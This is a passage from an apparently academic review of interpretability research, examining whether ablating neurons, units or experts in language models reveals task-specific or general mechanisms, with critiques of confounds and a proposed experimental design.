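|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
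| Formal | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The losses are still larger within domains than across them. Whether the neurons' activations are replaced with average values or with zeros, the social results in this model are significant in both directions, though the losses are under two points.

These versions answer part of the objection. If a constant part of the language neurons' activity also helped the model do sums, setting those neurons to zero would make it worse at sums, but the main test would miss the effect. These versions lowered performance in other domains by only 0.7 points on average, so the selected neurons do seem to matter mainly in their own domain.

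But the researchers had still chosen those neurons by the contrast. Neuron B isn't on any list, so changing the ablation method can't reveal its role. Even if no two tasks shared a neuron, 46 lists of 1,770 would contain about 81,000 neurons, less than 5% of those in Qwen2.5-32B. The experiments therefore left more than 95% of the model's neurons intact, including any that contribute equally to every task.

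The smaller losses also suggest that the models depend less on the selected neurons than the main figures imply. As Han and colleagues explain, values from the altered input push the model towards the wrong answer as well as removing information. Formal tasks lost 32.9 points with those values, but only 6.2 when the same neurons were set to zero. Without another formal task's top 1,770 neurons, Qwen2.5-32B still solved most of the problems it had solved before. Other neurons may compensate, or each task may depend on a larger set.

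### Dilution, or a shared part coming into view

Han and colleagues also varied how many neurons they selected. The overlaps below are averages over the six models, and the losses are for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
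| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Elsewhere, the supplement lists this model's within-domain loss as 24.0 points at 0.1%. The 18.3 here matches an average that weights the four domains equally.

At 5%, the loss across domains reaches 16.6 points, nearly as much as the loss within domains at 0.1%. Each addition to the list is also less specific to its domain than the one before. Going from 0.1% to 1% adds 10.7 points of loss within domains and 4.2 across them, while going from 1% to 5% adds 14.0 within and 10.4 across. Losses from separate groups of neurons don't have to add up, but the neurons ranked between 1% and 5% seem to matter almost as much to other domains as to their own.

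Han and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which longer lists take in weaker and less specialized neurons that many tasks share. They add that larger sets overlap more anyway, which is true, but two random lists of 5% would overlap by only about 2.6%, so chance doesn't explain most of the 10.2%. If dilution only means adding neurons that hardly matter, it can't explain the losses either, because neurons irrelevant to other domains would not raise the loss there from 2.0 to 16.6 points.

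Two explanations remain. The longer lists may include a part of the model that tasks from several domains share, with each neuron contributing a little. Alternatively, giving about 88,000 neurons (the top 5%) their values from the altered input may push the model towards the wrong answer regardless of which neurons they are. If every neuron took those values, the model would probably choose the wrong answer on almost every pair, and the difference between domains would disappear.

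A random control would help here more than anywhere else in the study. If exchanging the values of a random 5% of neurons caused a loss of about 15 points, the loss across domains would be weak evidence of sharing, but if the random loss were only one or two points, the shared part would be real. The researchers could then disable only the neurons that appear on lists from different domains, and compare the loss with the loss from disabling an equal number that appear on only one domain's lists. The shared part would still consist of neurons that react to the differences within pairs, and might, for example, compare the two answers. The experiment would still miss neurons like B.

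The study's only published example of free writing also uses the 5% threshold. Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature, and set the top 5% of either language neurons or physical neurons to zero. Zeroing the language neurons caused grammar and spelling mistakes but left the physics correct, while zeroing the physical neurons produced well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions. This method avoids the problem of matching values, because zeros replace whatever the neurons were doing, and the free writing could have revealed damage to general writing or reasoning. However, the test covers only one question and one model, and the physics mistakes would need to be counted over many questions.

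### Shared parts of other kinds

Language models contain some general machinery that a contrast can't detect, such as massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that setting these activations to zero (zero ablation) ruined the predictions of two LLaMA2 models, while setting them to their average (mean ablation) did no harm, because their values hardly vary between inputs. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they also stay much the same across tasks. Exchanging them for the values from an altered input should therefore do nothing, because the two sets of values would be almost identical. Of these three methods, only zero ablation reveals how much the model depends on them.

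Two of the six models in the 46-task study also collapse when a very small set of units is set to zero. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added noise to a short text, ranked units by how much they reacted, and set them to zero one after another until the model collapsed. Qwen2.5-32B collapsed after 45 units and Qwen2.5-72B after three. Without those three units, Qwen2.5-72B scored zero on seven benchmarks, including tests of maths, code, general knowledge and following instructions. As with Qwen2.5-3B in Liu and colleagues' ablations, these scores suggest that the model had stopped giving usable answers.

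This doesn't contradict Han and colleagues' findings. They searched among the neurons inside feed-forward blocks, while most of Qin and colleagues' units are coordinates of a block's output. A model can have both specialized neurons inside its blocks and a few coordinates that all its output depends on.

Disabling neurons inside the blocks can also cause general damage, at least in small models. Qin and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In Llama-3.2-3B, it rose from 13 to 17 when they disabled the ten most sensitive neurons inside the blocks, and to 498 when they disabled 1,000, about 0.4% of the total. They consider this mild compared with the effect of disabling four output units, which raised perplexity to more than 380,000. But the rise to 498 is still a severe loss in the ability to predict ordinary text, which no task-specific benchmark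 would have measured.

Those four output units also show a problem with scoring units individually. Disabling any one of them hardly changed Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity, and disabling any three raised it to 30 at most. The collapse occurred only when all four were disabled. An attribution score estimates the effect of changing one neuron while the others stay the same, so every neuron in a group can have a low score even when the group as a whole is vital.

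Backups can distort a ranking in a similar way. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (*Slaying the Hydra*, 2026) studied a GPT-2 circuit that works out which of two people receives something. The circuit's main attention heads have backups that take over when they fail. When the researchers replaced each group on its own and measured the effect, the backups scored 0.74 and the main heads 0.14. When they also held later parts of the model at their normal values so that nothing could compensate, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

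Vaidyanathan and colleagues also propose a specificity score, which is the loss on the target task minus the average loss on other tasks. This lowers the score of a circuit whose disruption harms every task. But like Han and colleagues, they measure the loss on the other tasks with altered inputs, so a component that never varies between an original input and its altered version adds nothing to the measured harm.

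The 46-task study leaves out attention heads, which may be the components that unrelated tasks share most. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier work on GPT-2 Medium in which two tasks, working out who receives something and naming the colour of an object, shared about 78% of their most important heads. The proposed explanation is that in both tasks the model detects a repeated item, suppresses it and copies another. Li and Subramani likewise found that circuits of heads and whole blocks were general in models where circuits of neurons were task-specific. Han and colleagues' results therefore support specialization among feed-forward neurons, but a model with such neurons could still use the same heads for every task.

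### No general benchmark after the ablations

Han and colleagues did not test the models with disabled neurons on a standard general benchmark such as MMLU. Their 45 other tasks are a partial substitute, and in some ways better than a single benchmark, because they are varied and include tasks closely related to each target. The intact models also do well on them, so scores have plenty of room to fall.

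They are less suitable for detecting damage to abilities that all tasks need. The main test leaves intact whatever the two halves of a pair have in common. The score depends only on which of two given answers the model gives a higher probability. A model could lose the ability to write a paragraph, follow a long argument or recall an obscure fact, and its score could stay the same.

The rule for including tasks narrows the range further. It makes the attribution scores more trustworthy, since a model that can't do a task has no working mechanism to find, but it also removes the problems that are hardest for each model. For example, only one model passed the task of multiplying and dividing three numbers written out in words, so it is missing from the results for the other five. Like the multiple demand network in people, a language model's shared neurons might matter most when a problem is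 difficult.

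## Testing the method on systems whose parts are known

When researchers disable, or ablate, neurons in an ordinary language model, they can't check the result against a known answer. They can in systems whose parts are already known. Engineers designed every part of a computer chip, and researchers can train a model so that a chosen part handles a chosen subject. If ablation can distinguish specific parts from general ones, it should do so in these systems.

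### A chip running three games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

| Effect of removing one transistor | Transistors | Share |
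|---|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 45% |
| No game starts | 1,560 | 44% |
| One or two games fail to start | 385 | 11% |

Some transistors in the last row stopped only one game when removed, even though the engineers didn't design a "Donkey Kong transistor". The chip's transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, which any program can use. Suppose that, of the games tested, only Donkey Kong uses a certain instruction while starting up, and that the instruction depends on one transistor. Removing that transistor would stop only Donkey Kong in the test, but it would also stop any other program that used the instruction. For this reason, Jonas and Kording warn that these results are unlikely to generalize to other games.

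The ablation itself gave a correct result, because Donkey Kong did need the transistor and the other two games didn't. The mistake is to conclude that the transistor serves Donkey Kong. With only three tasks, this mistake is easy to make. If 30% of all games need a certain transistor, the chance that exactly one of three randomly chosen games needs it is:

3 × 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.44

A part that nearly a third of all games need would therefore look specific to one game 44% of the time. With 46 games chosen at random, the chance falls below one in 500,000. But the games have to differ from one another, since testing 46 versions of Donkey Kong would be little better than testing one. Some of Han and colleagues' 46 tasks are close variants of each other, so they are a weaker test than 46 distinct tasks would be.

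The other two rows are also easy to misread. The 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary may matter later in a game, because the simulation covered only the start. And a transistor that all three games need may still do something narrow, such as storing one digit of a number, in which case it is general only in the sense that many programs use it.

Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would be more informative if the chip did only one thing, such as repeating the same mathematical operation at every step. A language model solving bare sums comes closer to this than one solving word problems.

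### Double dissociations without separate abilities

A double dissociation is meant to be stronger evidence than a loss on one task, but in 1995 the psychologist David Plaut showed that it can also mislead. He damaged a small neural network that he and Tim Shallice had developed to read words aloud by way of their meaning. The network had no separate modules for concrete and abstract words, but damage in one place impaired its reading of abstract words more, and severe damage in another impaired its reading of concrete words more.

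Damage to different connections had opposite effects because the network arrived at a word's meaning in two stages. One set of connections turned the letters into a rough pattern of meaning, and a loop of further connections corrected errors in that pattern. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, which helped the loop correct their errors. When Plaut damaged the connections from the letters, the loop could still correct the errors for many concrete words, so the network did worse on abstract words. When he severely damaged the loop, the network did worse on concrete words because it had come to depend on the loop to read them.

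A defender of double dissociations could reply that the network did have two parts with different functions, and that the damage revealed them. The only error would be naming the parts after the words affected by the damage. John Bullinaria and Nick Chater defended the inference on other grounds, also in 1995. They damaged small networks trained on two tasks and concluded that, without some form of modularity, only single dissociations remain once a network is so large that individual connections matter little. Language models are far larger than these networks, but some can collapse after losing a handful of units, so their size may not fully protect them from double dissociations that arise without modularity.

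Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, produced a double dissociation between two tasks that are the same. They trained small networks to add two pairs of numbers, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each pair had its own input and output units. After training, the researchers froze the weights and searched for the ones needed for each pair. Removing those weights had these effects on accuracy:

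| Network | Weights removed | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Those for the first sum | 20% | 94% |
| Feed-forward | Those for the second sum | 92% | 21% |
| Recurrent | Those for the first sum | 2% | 100% |
| Recurrent | Those for the second sum | 99% | 2% |

The networks had learned addition twice, once for each pair of numbers. The result shows that the two sums depend on different weights, but it would be wrong to infer that they require different abilities. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a network to learn to send both pairs through the same adder, because its weights have to move information as well as transform it.

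They also trained networks to either add or multiply, with the same input and output units for both operations. In these networks, the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Language models are more like this second case, because every task uses the same vocabulary for input and output. But a model could still learn separate adders for "86 + 15" and for the same sum in words. Researchers should therefore test an ability in another format, as Han and colleagues did with arithmetic, before describing a network as specific to that ability.

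### A language model with four experts

Chips and small networks differ from language models in many ways, so a better test is a language model whose parts were built in. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) started from two models with about a billion parameters each, Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B. They made four copies of every transformer block, called experts, and assigned one each to language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. In each layer, a small router sends each token to one of the four experts.

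Training had three stages:

1. The researchers trained the experts on 3,055 worked examples. GPT-4o had labelled every sentence with the expert that should handle it.
2. They froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 examples of following instructions.

The experts largely kept their first-stage specialties after the third stage. In the finished Llama version, the router mostly sent competition maths to the logic expert and texts about emotions to the social expert.

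Removing the logic expert substantially lowered scores on GSM8K and MATH, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), the project's later version, reports the same pattern in a three-billion-parameter model. Ablation therefore recovers the logic expert's intended role. In the smaller models, GSM8K is better evidence than MATH, because the intact Llama version solves 34.7% of GSM8K problems but only 4.6% of MATH problems, so its MATH score has little room to fall.

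Removing the social expert, after which the score rose, also serves as a control ablation because all four experts are the same size. In a separate comparison, AlKhamissi and colleagues removed whichever expert they judged least relevant to each benchmark. The GSM8K score rose from 34.7% to 39.0% in the Llama version and from 45.5% to 47.6% in the OLMo version. Removing an expert therefore doesn't by itself lower the maths score.

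However, this is an easier test than ablation in an ordinary model. When one expert is removed, the router presumably sends its tokens to another expert, which is a complete block copied from the same original. Zeroing units in an ordinary model provides no such replacement, so general damage is more likely.

The results were less clear on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, which cover many subjects. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the subtasks into four groups to match the experts. Some groups relied on distinct experts, but others relied on several. For example, removing the world-knowledge expert also harmed performance on the social subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Those subtasks may need both kinds of processing, or GPT-4o may have put some of them in the wrong group. The Llama version's MMLU scores provide little evidence, because the intact model scores 31.2% and guessing would score 25%.

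Removing the language expert lowered scores on every benchmark, usually to chance. An experimenter who didn't know its label would have called it general, and would have been right about this model, because the router sends most tokens to that expert in the early layers, whatever the task. The label describes the sentences the expert was first trained on, not its role in the finished model.

AlKhamissi and colleagues compare this to the brain, where the language network processes words before other networks use their meaning. As with the earlier ablations of language units, we would need a test such as sums written without words to show whether the expert only processes the wording of the question or also helps to solve it.

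The researchers also tested whether the localizers from their earlier work could find the experts. Most of the top 1% of units from the language localizer were in the language expert, and the localizer that compares hard and easy sums mainly selected units in the logic expert. The theory of mind localizer failed to find the social expert. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that its ten pairs of stories were too few, which fits the poor results from the same stories in ordinary models.

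Selective activity can mislead even where the language localizer succeeded. Most of the units it selected are in the one expert that every benchmark depends on, including the maths tests.

### Confining a subject to chosen neurons

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* gives each expert a specialty but leaves the model free to learn the same thing elsewhere. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, try to control where learning happens. Training normally adjusts every weight according to its gradient, which indicates how changing the weight would affect the model's error. Gradient routing multiplies gradients by a mask that depends on the text:

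routed gradient = mask × ordinary gradient

Parts of the model where the mask is 1 learn from a text as usual, and parts where the mask is 0 learn nothing from that text. The mask affects only learning, so every text still runs through the whole model.

In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". They routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, or 640 in total. They later removed these neurons and measured how well the model predicted virology text and general educational text. Their losses convert to these perplexities, where lower is better:

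| Text | Intact | Neurons removed | After brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 13.4 | 72.5 | 16.1 |
| General | 18.6 | 129.5 | 19.2 |

Immediately after the removal, perplexity was 5.4 times as high as before on virology text and 7.0 times as high on general text. These results alone would suggest that the neurons were general and perhaps least important for virology. That conclusion may be partly right, because routing virology to these neurons doesn't keep other subjects out of them. The researchers knew where they had put virology, but not what else the neurons did.

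Cloud and colleagues then retrained the damaged model for 32 steps on general text, then for 20 steps on two virology examples. Perplexity on general text returned to within about 3% of its original value, but on virology text it was still 20% higher. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement made little difference, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

Brief retraining may therefore help distinguish general disruption, which the model can quickly repair, from the loss of a particular subject. But this experiment favours general text, because most of the retraining used it. A fairer control would remove 640 neurons from an ordinary model and retrain it in the same way. If virology also lagged behind general text in that model, the gap in the original experiment would be weak evidence of where the first model had stored its knowledge of virology.

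Cloud and colleagues also ran comparisons in a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. They tried to confine what the model learned from stories mentioning trees, forests or woodland to extra neurons, which they then deleted. This also harmed the model's performance on other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of text they had routed to the extra neurons. At first, tree stories seemed harder to relearn after their method than after RMU, an established way of removing knowledge. The two methods were about equal once they corrected for the general decline, so part of the apparently specific loss was general damage.

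In an online discussion of *Gradient Routing*, one of the researchers says this way of applying it hurt performance a lot, and that masking individual parameters instead of activations works much better. A cleaner separation would make a better positive control, if experimenters still measure performance on other subjects before and after the removal.

Another design, DEMix, shows the opposite problem. In DEMix, one set of feed-forward blocks processes only the tree stories and another set processes only the rest. Deleting the first set worsened the model's predictions on tree stories when all of them were labelled, but improved those predictions when some labels were missing. The second set had trained on far more text, including the unlabelled tree stories, and could process tree stories in place of the first. An ablation can therefore show no loss even when the deleted part processed only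 the target subject.

### Selective regions and shared experts

Recording a part's activity is easier than removing it, but recordings can't replace ablation. In the chip, Jonas and Kording found transistors whose switching closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. They knew from the chip's design that these transistors weren't directly related to that brightness, and suggest that the switching and the brightness both probably varied with the stage of the game.

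The topographic model in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (June 2026) raises the same issue. Its training encourages nearby units to respond alike, but the researchers didn't decide what each region would do, so the model isn't a positive control in the same sense as the experts are. They used localizers to find selective regions:

| Region | Contrast | Selectivity (standard deviations) |
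|---|---|---|
| Language | Sentences against non-words | 1.39 |
| Multiple demand | Maths questions against stories | 0.54 |
| Theory of mind | False beliefs against false photographs | 0.15 |

These values measure how much more strongly the regions respond to one kind of input than another, not what the model loses without them. The contrasts also differ, so a selectivity of 1.39 for language and 0.15 for theory of mind doesn't mean that the language region is nine times as specialized. The multiple demand contrast is especially ambiguous because it compares maths with stories instead of hard problems with easy ones, so a region that served only maths would also appear selective.

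The model also accepts images, and the reported causal tests concern vision. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units almost entirely stopped the model from recognizing faces but left its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. Suppressing the regions for the other three categories hardly affected its recognition of faces. The face region's selectivity is 0.36, lower than the multiple demand region's, so a region with modest selectivity can still have a large causal effect.

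This is better evidence than selectivity alone, but the researchers subtracted the difference between the units' usual response to faces and their response to other categories. That actively pushes the model away from recognizing a face, much as values from an altered input push it towards the wrong answer. Setting the units to zero or to an average instead would show more directly whether the model needs them to recognize faces.

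Many recent language models also have experts whose roles nobody assigned. In these mixture-of-experts models, each layer has many feed-forward blocks (the experts), and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compared which experts such models use for different languages. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, routing for other languages differed most from routing for English in the early and late layers, and least in the middle layers. This suggests that languages share many of the middle experts, while some experts near the input and output serve particular languages.

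The pattern concerns languages, so it doesn't show whether experts also specialize in subjects such as maths or law. It also shows only which experts the model uses, and the model might perform just as well without them. An experimenter could test both questions by blocking the experts the model uses most for one subject, letting the router choose among the rest, and testing the model on that subject and several others.

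## Why the cases disagree, and an experiment that would separate the two readings

The experiments on ordinary language models differ in how researchers chose the network, what they did to it and what they tested afterwards. These differences explain several results that look contradictory.

| Study | Selection | Ablation | Control | Target tests | General tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
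| Liu and colleagues | Units that are active together | Ten networks, under 2% of GPT-2's units | Random 15% | Eight datasets | None | Large falls on several tasks |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Block outputs that respond more to sentences than to non-words | Top 1% | Random 1%, three draws | Three language benchmarks | None | Severe falls |
| Jamaa and colleagues | Block outputs that respond more to false beliefs, or to hard sums | Top 1% set to zero | Random 1%; lowest *t* | Theory of mind; maths | Arithmetic units on theory of mind | No more harm than controls |
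| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Block outputs that separate theory of mind stories from others | Up to 1% set to zero | *t* closest to zero | Theory of mind; pragmatics | Two language datasets; boxes; analogies | Slightly more harm than controls, effect on language unclear |
| Christ and colleagues | Weights important for maths but not for general text | Set to zero | Random weights | Maths problems | Reading, general knowledge and others | Maths collapses, the rest mostly holds |
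| Bair and colleagues | Attention heads whose removal lowers maths scores | Five heads switched off | Random batches, used to find the heads | Maths problems | Four benchmarks | Maths falls by 23 to 60 points, the rest by 1.3 at most |
| Li and Subramani | Circuits of heads and blocks, or of neurons | Set to zero | Random sets of equal size | Six tasks | The other five tasks | General for heads and blocks, specific for neurons |
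| Hanna and colleagues | Connections that separate minimal pairs | Everything outside the circuit takes altered-input values | Other tasks' circuits | Ten tasks | The other nine tasks | Little overlap, some transfer between similar tasks |
| Han and colleagues | Neurons that separate minimal pairs | Top 0.1% take altered-input values | Other domains' neurons | Tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains | 25.9 points lost within domains, 2.5 across |

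### Why language units look vital in one study and not in another

Models depended far more on the language units that AlKhamissi and colleagues found than on the language neurons that Han and colleagues found. Without the language units, models wrote gibberish and would probably have failed any task given in words. Models without the language neurons did almost as well as before on tasks in other domains, although many of those tasks were also in English.

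The cases most likely disagree because the studies use different contrasts. The first study's contrast covers almost everything that makes a text readable, while the second's covers only details such as grammatical number. A model that can no longer distinguish singular from plural will make grammatical mistakes, but it can still infer that an iron chain sinks.

The choice of replacement values also contributes to the difference. On a physics problem, each language neuron's value was replaced with its value on the altered version of that problem. "A rubber duck" and "an iron chain" are both singular, so a neuron that distinguishes singular from plural should have nearly the same value for both, and swapping the values hardly disables it. This can't be the whole explanation, because replacing the values with zeros or averages also caused losses of less than one point in other domains.

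The kind of unit matters too. In an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the units are coordinates of each block's output, and 1% of them is an average of 41 out of 4,096 per block. Each coordinate holds the sum of what all earlier blocks wrote there. Han and colleagues instead disabled neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, an average of 28 of the 27,648 in each block, and a neuron carries only its own contribution.

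An experimenter could test whether the contrast or the kind of unit explains the disagreement by selecting four sets of units in one model. Contrasting sentences with non-words would give one set of block outputs and one of neurons, and contrasting singular with plural would give another of each. The experimenter would adjust the sizes of the sets until replacing any one of them lowered grammar scores by the same amount, use the same replacement values throughout, and then test sums written in symbols. If the model failed the sums when either sentence set was replaced, but not when either singular-plural set was, the contrast would explain the disagreement. If it failed when either set of block outputs was replaced, but not when either set of neurons was, the kind of unit would explain it.

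### Maths and social reasoning

The weights found by Christ and colleagues, the heads found by Bair and colleagues and the neurons found by Han and colleagues all matter much more for maths than for most of the other tests. The exception is the arithmetic localizer, which compares hard sums with easy ones and so cancels out whatever both need. Li and Subramani's results are also compatible with the others, because a block can serve many tasks even if each of its neurons serves only a few.

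All four studies that tested for social reasoning found weak or inconsistent effects, so their results agree more than they seem to. The studies used different stimuli and units, so a poor set of stories is unlikely to be the only problem. Social reasoning may not be a single ability in language models, or it may rely largely on parts that other tasks also use.

### One loss that looks like several

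Even a well-chosen network can look specific when the damage is general, because tests differ in difficulty. A common model of test scores, which leaves out guessing, is the logistic curve:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose an ablation lowers the model's ability by exactly one unit on everything:

| Test | Before | After | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 99.0% | 97.3% | 1.7 |
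| Easy | 95.0% | 87.5% | 7.5 |
| Medium | 50.0% | 26.9% | 23.1 |
| Very hard | 5.0% | 1.9% | 3.1 |

If the medium test is maths and the easy one is grammar, the network looks specific to maths. Measuring the share of accuracy lost doesn't fix this, because the model has lost 46% of its maths score and 8% of its grammar score. That measure corrects for guessing but not for difficulty.

Log-odds do correct for it here, because every test loses exactly 1. But this works only if all the tests follow equally steep curves. A word problem with many steps might lose 2 when a short question loses 1. Experimenters therefore have to measure how much general damage lowers the log-odds on each test, which they can do with control ablations.

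Han and colleagues avoid much of the problem by using tasks of similar difficulty. Their models' average scores were between 81% and 85% in all four domains, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain why losses were ten times as large within domains as across them.

A double dissociation escapes the problem without any assumption about the shape of the curves, provided that both tasks get worse with damage. The psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner examined this condition in 1988. If damage improves one task while harming the other, a single kind of damage can produce the crossed pattern. For example, suppose damage makes a model more likely to name an object's current location. False-belief scores will fall and true-belief scores will rise:

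| | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 75% | 65% |
| Without network A (more damage) | 40% | 72% |
| Without network B (less damage) | 60% | 68% |

Losing A is worse for false beliefs and losing B is worse for true beliefs, although the networks differ only in the amount of damage.

Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a stricter pattern they called a reversed association, in which scores on two tasks move together between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. Suppose the intact model scores 80% on maths and 90% on grammar. Without one network it scores 40% and 85%, and without another it scores 72% and 60%. Removing either network lowers both scores, but the maths score is higher and the grammar score lower after the second ablation than after the first. No single quantity can produce all three pairs of scores if each task always improves or always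 worsens as that quantity grows. Experimenters should therefore check that both scores have fallen below those of the intact model before relying on a double dissociation.

Another approach is to compare ablations that cause the same total damage. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) took five models with about a billion parameters and set 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one component of a layer to zero. Another language model then checked the answers for 21 symptoms of aphasia, such as drifting off topic or repeating a phrase. Damage to feed-forward components caused at least one symptom in 59.4% of answers, compared with 56.8% for attention components.

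If there were only one kind of damage, ablations with equal totals should produce the same mix of symptoms. Roll and colleagues matched ablations with similar totals and found that the mix still differed between types of component, so there must be more than one kind. The difference is modest. Their measure of distance between the two sets of symptom rates was 3.7 percentage points overall, and 8.1 when they removed a component completely. Because the comparison is between types of component, it doesn't show that any group of units serves one task.

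### Floors and ceilings

The table of logistic losses also shows why very easy general tests are nearly useless. A general loss that lowers the score on a medium test from 50% to 27% lowers a score of 99% on an easy test by less than two points, which is easy to mistake for no change. On very hard tests, scores are already close to chance and have little room to fall.

A floor on scores can also make the same weights look specific in a small ablation and general in a larger one, as happened when Shomali and colleagues removed maths weights from Llama 3.2 1B. Once the maths score was close to zero, larger ablations could lower only the general score.

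The main comparison should use a size that leaves performance on every test well above chance. Experimenters should choose that size using questions that aren't in the comparison, so that they can't pick whichever size makes the network look most specific. They should also plot the results for every size, because a specific network should affect the target task at smaller sizes than it affects other tasks.

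### Layers that make up for damage

A model can lose a part it uses and still give nearly the same answers. Researchers at DeepMind named this the hydra effect in 2023, after finding that when they disabled one attention layer, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that this repair is incomplete and varies between prompts.

Part of the repair comes from rescaling. Before a block reads the residual stream, the model scales the vector to a standard size. Suppose a network contributes a vector of length 3, at right angles to a vector of length 4 from the rest of the model. Their sum has length 5. Without the network the length is 4, so rescaling makes everything that remains 5/4 as large as before. Other parts of the model that favour the right answer then have a larger effect, even though they haven't changed.

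Compensation may be why large models are hard to damage. Roll and colleagues found no detectable symptoms when they disabled components in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. When they damaged several layers at once, zeroing 25% of one feed-forward component's weights caused 41% of the answers to get stuck in repetition. The repetition rate stayed near 2% for one of the attention components. An experimenter who tested only single layers would have concluded that neither component was necessary.

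Compensation within the model can bias the comparison between specific and general networks in either direction. A backup may hide the effect of damaging a specific network, or later layers may repair general damage on easy questions but not on hard ones, which makes the network look specific to the hard task. Damage in an early layer also leaves more layers that can compensate. In Han and colleagues' models, only the language neurons appeared in substantial numbers in the early layers. Controls should therefore come from the same layers as the network being tested.

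Experimenters can also measure the effect with and without compensation, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues did by holding later parts of the model at their normal values. If later layers are free to react, the result shows how well the model performs without the network. Holding them fixed shows what the network normally contributes.

### Values the model never meets

Zero can lie far outside a unit's normal range, so the damage from zero ablation may have little to do with the unit's usual role.

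A neuron's average can also be a value it never takes. For example, a neuron that has a value of 10 on one text in ten and zero on the others has an average of 1. Setting a thousand neurons to their averages at once creates a combination that probably never occurs either.

Roll and colleagues describe their lesions as a stress test of the model and warn against inferring a component's normal function from the resulting symptoms. They got similar results whether they used averages or zeros, which makes it less likely that zeros alone caused the pattern. But unfamiliar combinations could be a problem with both methods.

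Experimenters can reduce the risk of clashing activity by taking all the replacement values from one real text. An unrelated passage of ordinary prose is a better source than the other half of a minimal pair, which would leave in place whatever both halves need. If a neuron helps with every kind of problem but is quiet during ordinary prose, values from that passage will disable it. The values can still clash with activity elsewhere in the model, so experimenters should compare the network with control units that receive values from the same passage.

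### The form of the answer

A network can also look specific because the target and the general tests ask for different kinds of answer. These invented losses, in percentage points, come from a network that helps the model pick an answer letter:

| | Answer letter | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 30 | 4 |
| History | 28 | 3 |

An experimenter who tested maths with answer letters and history with written answers would find a loss of 30 points in maths and 3 in history, and would report a maths network. Testing both subjects in both formats would reveal the mistake.

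Jamaa and colleagues had the models generate their choices to check that they could understand the prompt and select an option. An experiment that also compares the probabilities of the answers can distinguish a loss of knowledge from trouble giving the answer.

### Building the experiment

An experiment that separates the two readings has to deal with all of these confounds at once. Suppose the question is whether a model has a network for maths. The experiment begins with four steps:

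1. **Find the networks.** Split the questions for every task in half, and use only one half to choose neurons. Score each neuron by how far its activity differs from its average on ordinary prose, multiplied by its gradient. A minimal pair would cancel a neuron that helps with every problem, but this score can find it.
2. **Disable them at several sizes.** Try, for example, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the neurons. Use values from unrelated prose for the main result, then repeat it with averages and zeros.
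3. **Disable the controls.** Draw many sets of each of three kinds: random neurons, neurons from the same layers that are equally active, and neurons that are equally influential. The influential sets should worsen the prediction of ordinary text by as much as the network does.
4. **Run the tests.** Use the questions set aside at the start, plus tasks that played no part in choosing the neurons, so that the choice doesn't guarantee the result. Include near neighbours of maths, such as physics and code, and unlike subjects. Test each ability at several levels of difficulty and with both kinds of answer.

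The first step should produce three sets of neurons of equal size. Network A holds the neurons that rank highest for maths but not for several other tasks. Network B holds the neurons that rank high for nearly all the tasks. Network C holds the neurons at the top of the maths list, with nothing removed, so it may contain neurons of both kinds.

The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. If a network were no different from its *n* controls, ablating it would still do more damage than ablating any of them with probability 1/(*n* + 1). For a single model, that probability is one in four with three random sets, as in AlKhamissi and colleagues' study, and one in a hundred with 99.

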